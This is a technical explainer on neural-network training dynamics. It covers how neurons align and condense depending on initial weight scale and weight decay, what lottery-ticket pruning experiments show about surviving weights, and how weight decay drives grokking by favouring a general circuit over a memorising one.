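Pinson tested her theory on small two-class versions of CIFAR-10, with greyscale images of aeroplanes and cats in one class and of cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons. In the first run, it started with very small weights and trained on 200 images, and the loss plateaued before it fell. The neurons closest to their target directions at step 500, before the drop, ended up with the largest norms. Even the angles at initialisation largely predicted the final norms.

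Many neurons in the trained network pointed in nearly the same direction. Pinson merged such neurons by replacing them with one whose squared norm is the sum of theirs. This preserves the output because a ReLU neuron's contribution grows with the square of the combined norm of all its weights, so neurons with norms of 3 and 4 become one with a norm of 5. Merging all neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 left 150 of the 250 and raised the loss by only 0.1%. Some of those 150 may also be unnecessary, since merging doesn't remove a neuron that stayed small but points in a different direction from the others. The run used batches of four images, so gradient noise could have helped align neurons, though probably not much at a learning rate of 0.001.

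At a more conventional initial scale, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the plateau disappeared. The neurons aligned less, and Pinson could no longer merge them without affecting the loss. The same was true when she also raised the number of images to 2,000 and the batch size to 32, although the neurons aligned more than with 200 images. Exponential growth was less distinct in these runs, but the early angles still predicted the final norms fairly well.

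Pinson explains the effect of more data by arguing that a more complex dataset has more target directions, so fewer neurons compete for each. She also calls the network trained on 2,000 images underparameterised, meaning that it has fewer parameters than examples. But it has about 257,000 parameters, so a shortage of parameters can't be why merging failed.

### Neurons that catch up later

Pinson gives two reasons why no single early measurement identifies all the neurons that will matter. If the competition were settled within the first few hundred steps, an engineer could remove the losing neurons then and train only the rest.

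Some groups of neurons start growing much later than others. The growth rate depends on ‖γ‖, which is larger for groups whose inputs are longer vectors or whose neurons are active on more examples. In a test with four clusters of inputs of different lengths, the neurons aligned at four different speeds and the loss fell in four drops. Pruning by size after the first drop could remove the neurons that would have learned the other three clusters.

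The target directions can also move once the loss starts to fall. The errors are then no longer equal, so examples the network still gets wrong count for more in γ. The biases also grow, changing which examples activate each neuron. A neuron that pointed the wrong way at the start may now be close to a target and catch up with earlier winners. Pinson presents this as a possibility and notes that learning is generally slower by then.

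*Feature Purification* (2020) gives a theoretical example of a network changing a lot before its loss falls. It proves that, in its setting, gradient descent finds a rich set of features while accuracy is still around 50%, and that the neurons' activation patterns then have little correlation with the initial ones. It calls this stage "lottery ticket winning", after the sparse subnetworks that train well on their own. In Pinson's account, such a subnetwork consists of the neurons closest to their target directions when growth began, which aren't always the neurons that were closest at initialisation.

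### Silent alignment in linear networks

Before these experiments, Maennel and colleagues (2018) used informal arguments to describe how neurons in ReLU networks turn before they grow. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, worked out the same effect for linear networks and named it silent alignment, because the directions change while the loss barely changes.

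A two-layer linear network computes a · Wx, where each row of W holds one neuron's input weights and a holds the output weights. Suppose the desired output is s(β · x), where β is a vector of length 1 and s is the strength of the signal. Suppose also that the inputs are whitened, which means that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. While the output is still close to zero,

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = saβᵀ,

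with time measured so that the learning rate is 1. The output weights and the part of W along β therefore reinforce each other and grow as e^(st), while the rest of W keeps its small initial values. Every neuron's input weights end up close to the line through β, so the neurons become copies of one another, up to scale and sign.

Alignment takes about 1/s regardless of the initial scale σ, but the loss starts to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²). With s = 1, this time is about 4.6 for σ = 0.1 and 13.8 for σ = 0.001. Smaller initial weights therefore delay the fit but not the alignment, which separates the two phases more clearly.

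Atanasov and colleagues tracked alignment through the tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another, for each pair of examples. In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel had aligned with the task by about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300. The effect was weaker on unwhitened data, because the important directions kept changing while the loss fell.

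Pinson's main addition is that turning and growing overlap. Neurons already near their target grow noticeably while others are still turning, and this head start determines which neurons end up large.

### Initial scale and unused neurons

Whether neurons have to change direction depends on the size of the initial weights. If a neuron's input and output weights are both 10, raising each by 0.5% changes their product by about 1. If both are 0.01, each has to grow about 100-fold to produce the same change. In a wide network with large initial weights, the neurons' contributions can largely cancel at the start, so tiny adjustments to all of them are enough to fit the data. The network's random initial features stay nearly fixed, which researchers call lazy training or the kernel regime. With small initial weights, the neurons have to change direction before the network can fit anything, which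 is called feature learning.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, give the boundary for two-layer ReLU networks. Suppose a network has m hidden neurons and all its weights start with a standard deviation of m^(−g). As m increases, the relative change of the input weights during training goes to zero if g is below ½ and grows without limit if g is above ½. For 1,000 neurons, g = ½ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.032 and g = 1 to 0.001. The usual initialization schemes in training software also have an exponent of ½, but apply it to the number of inputs or to an average of inputs and outputs.

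On the small side of this boundary, neurons condense, as they did with dropout. In one example, 100 ReLU neurons initialized with a standard deviation of 0.0001 learned a curve made of four ReLU pieces. They first gathered in a few directions, then spread into more as training went on. Condensation can also vary between layers of the same network. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer had clear groups of similar filters, much more distinct than those in the first.

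With large initial weights and no weight decay, neurons neither vanish nor merge, so a neuron's size is weak evidence of whether training made use of it.

In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights. They prove that, under mild conditions, by the end of the alignment phase each neuron either lies along one of a few directions or outputs zero on every training example. The number of directions depends on the data, and most earlier studies of particular datasets had found only one or two.

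Alignment can also leave the network without the neurons it needs. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which all the neurons turn away from a direction that a perfect fit requires. Training then converges to a loss above zero, even in the limit of infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. Unused neurons therefore aren't always available to later training.

### Condensation from large initial weights

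Weight decay can make neurons condense even when their initial weights are large. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* with 200 ReLU neurons that learned a curve from four points, at x = −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The curve is flat in the middle and rises on both sides, so two neurons would be enough. The weights and biases started with a standard deviation of about 0.12, which corresponds to g = 0.4. Training lasted 80,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength λ of 0.001. Every step used all four points, so there was no gradient noise.

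The network went through three stages:

1. **Fitting.** The loss reached its minimum after 447 steps, while the neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. Decay kept a small error in place. With a single training example, the output would fall short of its target by a fraction λ/(K + λ), where K is the example's entry in the tangent kernel. If K is 1, the shortfall is about 0.1%.

2. **Amplitude compression.** Decay shrank the neurons and with them the kernel, which depends on the squares of the weights. If K falls from 1 to 0.1, the shortfall rises to about 1%. This error turns each active neuron towards a direction in which it would reduce the error fastest, and the pull grows in proportion to the error. By about step 16,000, the neurons' sizes had nearly stopped changing, but their directions were still dispersed.

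3. **Condensation.** The remaining error now balanced the decay of the surviving neurons and continued to turn them. The spread of directions within each of the two main groups shrank roughly exponentially. For nearly aligned neurons at this balance, the equations give a rate of about λ per unit of time, which halves the spread about every 7,000 steps.

By the end, the active neurons formed tight groups, and the learned curve closely matched the target between the training points. The error on new points fell long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking.

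Silent neurons took no part in this and only decayed. By the end of training, their contributions on any new input that activated them would have shrunk by a factor of about e¹⁶, or nine million. Decay therefore removed the silent neurons and merged the active ones in the same run.

An L2 penalty on both layers favours aligning neurons that are active on the same examples. If two such neurons make contributions of size 1 in directions 60° apart, their sum has size 1.73, but the penalty is proportional to 2. If both pointed along the sum, they could produce the same output with a penalty proportional to 1.73. The earlier result that the penalty is the same for one neuron as for two copies applies to neurons that already point the same way.

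Xu, Lin and colleagues compared this run with two others that had no decay. With the same large initial weights, the network fitted the points just as quickly but never condensed. With small initial weights (standard deviation 0.005), it fitted them more slowly and formed two dominant groups, although some small active neurons remained scattered. With large weights and decay, every active neuron joined a group, including a few small ones. Decay thus produced a similar result to small initial weights, but the network fitted the points first and simplified afterwards.

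The mathematical results for these stages rely on strong assumptions. The result for the fitting stage holds as the width goes to infinity. The results for the later stages assume that each neuron stays active on the same examples, and the last also assumes that each neuron's input and output weights have equal norms and that the attracting directions move slowly. Xu, Lin and colleagues chose these conditions partly because their runs appeared to satisfy them, and they analysed only networks with a single input. In three further experiments, networks trained on curves with three bends went through the same stages but also ended with more directions than the curves needed, so condensation can stop well before it reaches the smallest sufficient network.

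They also trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Each input was a list of nine numbers that included two neighbouring "anchors" between 1 and 4. Anchors 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for shifts of +5, +1, −2 and −8, and the model had to apply both shifts to the number just before the anchors. For example, 50 followed by anchors 1 and 2 gives 56. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and left out (3, 4) and (4, 3), which should both turn 50 into 40.

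Two runs with identical data and initial weights differed only in weight decay, which was 0 in one and 0.8 in the other. With decay, the query and key matrices shrank, and groups of their rows became aligned in both layers. The model trained with decay was also much more accurate on the two pairs it had never seen. Alignment may not have caused the better accuracy, since decay changed every parameter, including the embeddings. A weight decay of 0.8 is eight times the usual default for language models. The three-stage theory has no counterpart for transformers yet.

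## What lottery-ticket experiments show about the surviving weights

If initial weights largely determine which neurons grow, a small part of a network might learn the task on its own from the same starting values. Sparse networks trained from scratch usually end up less accurate than dense ones, which have all their weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained from their original initial weights. They called these subnetworks winning tickets because their random initial weights happen to suit the task.

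### How to find a winning ticket

Frankle and Carbin's procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, finds a ticket only after the full network has trained:

1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Repeat from step 2, keeping the deleted weights at zero, until the network is sparse enough.

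When each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, seven rounds leave 21% of the original weights (0.8⁷) and fifteen leave 3.5%. A mask marks each surviving weight with a 1 and each deleted weight with a 0. The ticket consists of the mask and the surviving weights' initial values.

In the two-weight example, full training from (0.9, −0.3) ends at (1.1, −0.1) and cannot reach (1, 0). Deleting the smaller weight, resetting the other to 0.9 and retraining reaches (1, 0).

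Frankle and Carbin first tested a network with 266,000 weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network reached its lowest loss on held-out images in 38% fewer training steps with 21% of its weights than with all of them. Its test accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. At 3.6%, its accuracy was back to the full network's level. Three small image classifiers gained up to about 3.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and were still more accurate than the full networks with just over 2% of their weights.

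To test whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but gave the surviving weights new random initial values. These networks became less accurate than the full network when about 21% of the weights remained, whereas the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%. The winning tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so their initial values were not simply close to their final ones.

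### A hypothesis and a conjecture

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be trained alone to at least the same test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork during ordinary training, though they describe this as untested. If they are right, larger networks would be easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

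The hypothesis can be true even if the conjecture is false. A subnetwork may be able to learn the task alone, even though ordinary training spreads it over all the weights. In the two-weight example, w₁ can fit the data alone, but the full network's solution at (1.1, −0.1) uses both weights.

### Rewinding to an early training step

Iterative magnitude pruning found no winning tickets in larger networks trained with their usual settings. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. The pruned network reached 73.7% accuracy when it was retrained from its initial weights, 2.4 points below the full network. Networks did almost as well when the surviving weights were chosen at random (73.1%) or kept in the same positions but given new random initial values (73.4%).

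Frankle and colleagues fixed this by resetting the survivors to their values from an early training step, a method called weight rewinding. They linked the right step to the effect of gradient noise. To measure this effect, they copied a network at step k and trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results,

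W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two trained networks. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. In the two-weight example, the line between (1, 0) and (½, ½) has no barrier, because every point on it fits the data. Two networks that compute the same function can still have a barrier between them if their neurons are in a different order, because averaging the weights then mixes unrelated neurons.

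The small MNIST network was stable from the start, but the larger networks became stable only after some training. The table shows how much of the training run this took.

| Network | Dataset | Full network | Sparse subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

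At these high sparsities, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy if Frankle and colleagues rewound them to about the training step where they became stable. Lower learning rates, or rates that rose gradually from zero, made some of the networks stable from the start, and these had winning tickets at initialisation. Stability and full accuracy are therefore correlated, though they appeared at different steps over part of the range of sparsities, and the experiments don't show that one causes the other.

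Rewinding also weakens the claim about initial weights. In ResNet-50, the surviving weights restart from the values they had after the full network trained for five passes through ImageNet, so the weights that were later pruned influenced those values.

### Keeping the trained values

In *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020) tested whether the surviving weights need to return to earlier values. They compared three ways to retrain a pruned network. Fine-tuning, the usual method, continues training from the final values at a small learning rate. Weight rewinding resets both the weights and the learning rate, and a new method resets only the learning rate.

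Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in image classification and translation. Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every case, and reduced ResNet-50 to about 17% of its weights without losing accuracy. Getting a good sparse network therefore doesn't require returning to early weights, and fine-tuning probably does worse because its learning rate is small. But learning-rate rewinding keeps the values that the surviving weights reached while training alongside the deleted ones, so it cannot show that the surviving weights would have trained well on their own.

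### Do the particular weights matter?

Frankle and Carbin discuss an objection from Zhuang Liu and colleagues, who found in 2019 that pruned networks train equally well from new random weights. VGG-19, an image classifier, matched its original accuracy on CIFAR-10 after losing up to 80% of its weights and retraining from new random values. If so, the initial values of the surviving weights do not matter, though their positions may.

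Frankle and Carbin reproduced this result but found that the initial values mattered at higher sparsities. With a gradually rising learning rate, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights, and new random values made these tickets much less accurate.

Frankle and colleagues later used weight rewinding to measure where this change happens in two similar networks. In VGG-16, even randomly chosen weights matched the full network as long as more than 16.8% remained. Between 16.8% and 1.2%, only subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning did. In ResNet-20, which is much smaller, random subnetworks matched the full network only above 80%, while those from iterative magnitude pruning did so down to 13.4%. The objection therefore holds for moderate pruning of very large networks, where almost any selection of weights can match the full network.

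In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) examined which properties of a ticket matter. They trained ordinary and Bayesian versions of ResNet-18, VGG-11 and ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images, on CIFAR-10. In the Bayesian versions, each weight is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The main pruning score for these networks was |μ|/σ, so weights that were small or uncertain were pruned first. In almost all cases, tickets with 10% of the weights were about as accurate as the dense network.

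Kuhn and colleagues then changed one property of each ticket at a time:

- They gave the survivors new random values.
- They shuffled the mask within each layer, so each layer kept the same number of weights in different positions.
- They shuffled the mask across the whole network.
- They spread the surviving weights so that every layer was equally sparse.

In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the first two changes had little effect on accuracy, but the other two removed the ticket's advantage. The number of weights in each layer therefore explains much of these tickets' success. The exact positions contributed a little, since tickets with new values in the original positions did slightly better than tickets with shuffled positions, though the original tickets still did best.

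The number of weights kept in each layer matters because layers differ greatly in size. In VGG-19, the first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights, while the last convolutional layer has over two million. Keeping a random 1.2% of all weights would leave about 21 in the first layer, so at least 43 of its filters would have none. Magnitude pruning avoided this by removing more weights from the deeper layers, which usually have the most.

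ViT-tiny, by contrast, lost much of its accuracy whichever property changed. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks already have a suitable structure for images, whereas a transformer has to learn it and so depends more on its initial weights, but they did not test this explanation. CIFAR-10 is also a small dataset for vision transformers, which developers usually pretrain on much more data.

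### Signs and deleted weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of the surviving weights' initial values matter. They gave these weights new random values, shuffled their old values, or set them all to the same magnitude. Each version trained poorly with random signs but well if every weight kept its original sign. A ticket with initial weights of 0.03, −0.11 and 0.07 could therefore start from 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05 instead. They conclude that training works well from many starting points with the right signs, but has difficulty moving a weight through zero.

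Another experiment tested whether it matters that pruning sets the deleted weights to zero. Freezing these weights at their initial values instead usually lowered accuracy. The researchers then set a deleted weight to zero only if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This worked as well as ordinary pruning at low sparsities and better at high ones. Part of the benefit of pruning therefore comes from completing a change that training had already begun.

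A mask from a trained network can improve a network whose weights have never trained. When Zhou and colleagues applied such a mask to the trained network's initial weights, accuracy on MNIST was almost 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. Keeping only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign raised accuracy to 80%. Also giving all the surviving weights in a layer the same size raised it to 86%, and the best result on CIFAR-10 was 41%. The masks contained information from a full training run.

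Later evidence on signs was mixed. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which using only the weights' signs worked less well than using their signs and sizes together. Oh, Baik and Lee attribute this to the normalisation layers, whose scale parameters are almost always positive, so resetting the sizes of these parameters loses information that their signs don't contain.

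Oh and colleagues started with learning-rate rewinding and recorded the final signs of the surviving weights. These signs, combined with new random sizes, helped only if the normalisation parameters kept their trained values. They then changed the pruning runs so that the network used a random mixture of its current and initial normalisation parameters at each step, which trained it to work even after those parameters were reset. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a new random network given only the mask and the signs.

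| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Signs from standard runs | Signs from modified runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27% | 75.3% | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41% | 69.4% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 21% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 59.2% |

These signs come from the end of pruning, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the weights' initial signs. Oh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Gadhikar and Burkholz, which found that resetting weights to their initial values can discard useful signs learned in training. The sparse network then has trouble relearning them because it has less capacity. If this is right, some of the deleted weights were useful early on because they helped the surviving weights reach the right signs.

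### Good subnetworks in random networks

Malach and colleagues published a proof in 2020 that, for any target network, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that approximates it. Pruning alone is enough to produce that subnetwork, without any training. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises the result.

A simple case shows why size helps. Suppose the target multiplies its input by 0.37, and the random network's weights are drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The network needs about 460 weights to have a 99% chance that one of them is within 0.01 of 0.37. If it can add several weights together, 20 are usually enough, because they form about a million subsets, and typically thousands of those add up to within 0.01 of 0.37.

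These proofs show that a good subset of weights exists, but they explain little about gradient descent, which adjusts the values of weights and does not search through subsets. The same argument applies to bad targets. A large enough random network contains a subnetwork that labels every image correctly and another that labels every image wrongly, so the existence of a subnetwork cannot explain why training finds a good one.

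An algorithm can search for such subnetworks directly. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* describes an earlier search that found one in an untrained Wide ResNet-50. The subnetwork matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Its weights stayed random, but the search was still a form of training because it used the training data to choose which weights to keep.

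### A toy network with visible features

It is hard to see what a mask preserves in an ordinary network. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses small networks that learn logical formulas. Each formula is true if at least one of its clauses is true, and a clause is true if all four of its variables are. A hidden neuron can detect a clause by responding positively to all four variables, with a bias that keeps it inactive when too few are true.

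A matrix C₀ mixes the variables before they reach the hidden layer. If the hidden layer has weights W, its response to the original variables is the product WC₀. Each entry of this product sums contributions from many weights, so deleting one weight can change a neuron's response to every variable. For example, if two weights contribute 0.5 and −0.7 to a response that should be positive, deleting the second changes the response from −0.2 to 0.5.

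In one representative run, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Bebchuk and Shavit made a mask of the largest 25% of the hidden layer's final weights and applied it to the initial weights. Even before retraining, this created many useful clause detectors and gave an accuracy of 0.856. Retraining raised the accuracy to 0.963.

Applying the same mask to the final weights without retraining reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725. The other 75% of the weights were therefore contributing to the trained network's output, although the ticket could learn to reach almost the same accuracy without them. This is evidence against a literal reading of the conjecture, in which training uses only the ticket and the remaining weights do nothing. But it comes from a single run of a very small network.

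Bebchuk and Shavit also compared networks with 256 hidden-layer weights, this time selecting tickets with a saliency based on Optimal Brain Surgeon. They averaged the results over five random seeds and three choices of mixing matrix.

| Hidden layer | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 0.707 |
| 32 neurons, random half of the weights | 256 | 0.736 |
| 32 neurons, winning ticket | 256 | 0.767 |
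| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 0.771 |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons helped even when the positions were random, and choosing the positions through training helped further. About 37% of places started close to a useful clause pattern under both random masks and tickets. But among the places that later became detectors, 69% started close in the tickets, compared with 55% under random masks.

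Some promising initial patterns did not develop into detectors when the full network was trained, mostly in neurons that had many other promising patterns. Retraining a ticket also often produced a detector for the same clause in a different neuron. The ticket thus preserved a good starting arrangement of weights, from which training could reach several solutions.

### Training sparse networks from the start

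Finding a ticket by repeated pruning takes far more computation than training the full network once. Frankle and Carbin had to train each network at least 15 times. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

Choosing the mask at or near initialisation can reduce the training needed to find a ticket. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes an algorithm that does this by searching for a whole subnetwork instead of scoring weights separately. The paper reports that the resulting tickets are about as accurate as those from weight rewinding, or more accurate. If this result holds in other networks, it would show that choosing good positions does not require fully training the network.

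Pruning can also happen gradually during a single training run. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) claims that this gives better accuracy than repeated training. Good sparse networks then take less training to obtain, but the deleted weights still take part in training until pruning removes them.

In dynamic sparse training, the network is sparse throughout, but the positions of its weights change. In a 2018 method that Frankle and Carbin describe, Bellec and colleagues replace weights that reach zero with new random connections. Suppose a network has 10,000 possible connections, uses 1,000 at a time and replaces 100 of them every 1,000 steps. After 50,000 steps, it has made 5,000 replacements and may have tried well over a third of the possible connections. If such a network performs as well as a dense one, training doesn't need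 all the weights at once, but it may still benefit from trying many of them.

### Were the discarded weights ever needed?

Winning tickets show that the surviving weights, once correctly chosen, can learn the task without the others. They don't show that the discarded weights were never needed, though people often infer this. Iterative magnitude pruning chooses the survivors by training the network first with all its weights and then with progressively fewer. The discarded weights may have affected which survivors became large during that training.

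Better evidence would come from choosing the surviving weights without training the full network, training them from their initial values, and reaching the same accuracy with a similar amount of training. Choosing weights at random meets the first condition. VGG-16 could lose about 80% of its weights at random and still match the full network's accuracy, so it didn't need any particular one of them. This supports the inference for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but not for sparser tickets, where random choices fail, or for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the survivors first had to train with the other weights.

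A weight can be useful during training but redundant afterwards. One reason is that extra neurons provide extra chances of a good start. Suppose a network has to output x for every positive input x, using bias-free ReLU neurons with small random weights. A neuron with a negative input weight is silent and never learns. One with a positive input weight succeeds under small training steps unless its output weight is negative and larger in size, in which case its input weight falls to zero before its output weight can become positive. If both weights come from the same symmetric distribution, a neuron succeeds with probability

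½ · (½ + ¼) = 3/8.

A network with one neuron therefore fails in five runs out of eight, while a network with ten neurons fails in only about 1% of runs. After training, one neuron would be enough. The other nine were useful only because nobody knew in advance which neuron would succeed. The lottery conjecture explains the value of large networks in the same way.

A weight can also improve the training of another weight. Suppose a ReLU neuron with an input of 1 and an input weight of 0.1 sends its activation to the output by two routes, with weights −0.2 and 0.4, and the desired output is 1. With small training steps, the input weight grows to about 0.84 and the two route weights to about 0.30 and 0.90. Deleting the second route after this training reduces the output to 0.25, but retraining the remaining weights restores it to 1, so the second route is redundant if those weights can adjust.

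Without the second route from the start, the first route's negative weight would have pushed the neuron's input weight down to zero, and the neuron would have stayed silent. The second route kept the neuron active long enough for the first route's weight to become positive. Rewinding the weights to a point after this sign change would preserve the benefit, but resetting them to their initial values would lose it.

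Magnitude pruning would delete the first route in this example because its weight is smaller. The example therefore doesn't show how often pruning discards weights that helped to train others. To measure that, an experimenter could remove the same set of weights at different points in training and continue each run to the end. If accuracy recovers only when the removal comes late, those weights were useful early in training, even though the finished network doesn't need them.

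## Competition between circuits that share a network

A trained network can contain two circuits that both fit the training data. Each is redundant as long as the other works, and training may keep one and shrink the other. The clearest examples come from grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data rises long after its training accuracy reaches 100%.

### A network that memorises before it calculates

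In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no gradient noise. Weight decay was strong enough to halve a weight that received no gradient from the loss about every 700 steps. The networks soon answered every training pair correctly, but their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

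By then they had learned a general method based on rotation. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113 for several whole numbers k, the key frequencies, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine. Trigonometric identities combine these into the sine and cosine for a + b. The logit for a possible answer c is then a weighted sum, over the key frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer. One network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's 1. The cosines for that wrong answer add up to only about 1.4 over all five frequencies, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

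Removing the key frequencies from this network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues used the same two removals to track the general method and the memorised answers during training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general circuit. In the third phase, which they call cleanup, weight decay removed the memorising components. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, although the general circuit had formed earlier.

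*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this delay to interference from the memorised solution. For example, on a new pair the general circuit might add 5 to the correct answer's logit while the memorising circuit adds 7 to a wrong answer's logit. If decay gradually shrinks the 7 to 4, the network's answer becomes correct as soon as the value falls below 5. A slow loss of parameters can therefore cause a sudden rise in accuracy.

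### Why weight decay favours one circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why decay removes the memorising circuit rather than the general one. The loss in this task is the negative log of the probability the network gives the correct answer. Once every training answer is correct, larger logits reduce this loss further, but they require larger weights, which decay opposes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm (the norm of all its weights).

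In their model, circuit i needs a norm of Pᵢ to contribute logits of a standard size, and wᵢ is its contribution relative to that size. In a ReLU network with K layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^K. The L2 penalty for the contribution wᵢ is therefore

(λ/2) Pᵢ² wᵢ^(2/K).

This penalty has the same form as the earlier one on a product of K weights, except that circuits now differ in Pᵢ, the parameter norm each needs to produce logits of a given size. If both circuits give the same logits on the training data, the training loss depends only on the sum of their contributions, and the penalty determines how that sum is split between them. Varma and colleagues prove that when K is 2 or more, the total loss is lowest when the circuit with the smallest Pᵢ contributes the whole sum. When K is below 2, every circuit contributes in proportion to Pᵢ^(−2K/(2−K)).

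They treat K as adjustable and set it to 1.2 in a simulation, with norms of 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one. By the formula, the general circuit should end with eight times the memorising circuit's contribution. The simulation showed grokking when the general circuit also learned more slowly than the memorising one. When both learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. When the general circuit's norm was 4 instead of 1, the test loss never fell.

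Efficiency therefore explains which circuit wins, and the difference in learning speed explains the delay. Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly.

### How more data makes memorising expensive

A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, whereas a general circuit already gets it right. The norm needed for memorising should therefore grow with the dataset, while the general circuit's norm stays the same.

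Suppose the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 900, and the memorising circuit needs 0.6 per training example. These figures are invented to show how the balance between the two circuits changes. The last column is calculated from the formula with K = 1.2.

| Training examples | Squared norm, memorising | Squared norm, general | General circuit's share of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
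| 500 | 300 | 900 | 16% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 74% |
| 6,000 | 3,600 | 900 | 89% |

The two circuits are equally efficient at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this case. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so it doesn't change the critical size.

To test the assumption about norms, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, so they could only memorise the examples. They trained others on so much data that over 95% of the logits' size came from the rotation method. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, and the general networks did not. The norms also varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some general ones.

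### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network will lose a general circuit if its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they had learned the general method, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to near zero, which they call ungrokking, even though the general circuit already answered every pair in the subset correctly. Accuracy dropped sharply below a critical subset size, and this size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Most of the nine other tasks they tried gave the same result.

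Networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, but these networks trained on no new examples. The general circuit became redundant because a more efficient circuit could fit the remaining examples.

Near the critical size, the theory allows both circuits to survive and give intermediate test accuracy, but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues looked for this "semi-grokking" in 200 runs, with datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and found at least six clear cases. In another run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy stayed around 55% for ten million steps, then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. They suggest that training had produced a more efficient version of the general circuit.

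The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs. Networks that started with a complete general circuit ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. A general circuit can thus survive on a dataset too small to produce it. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

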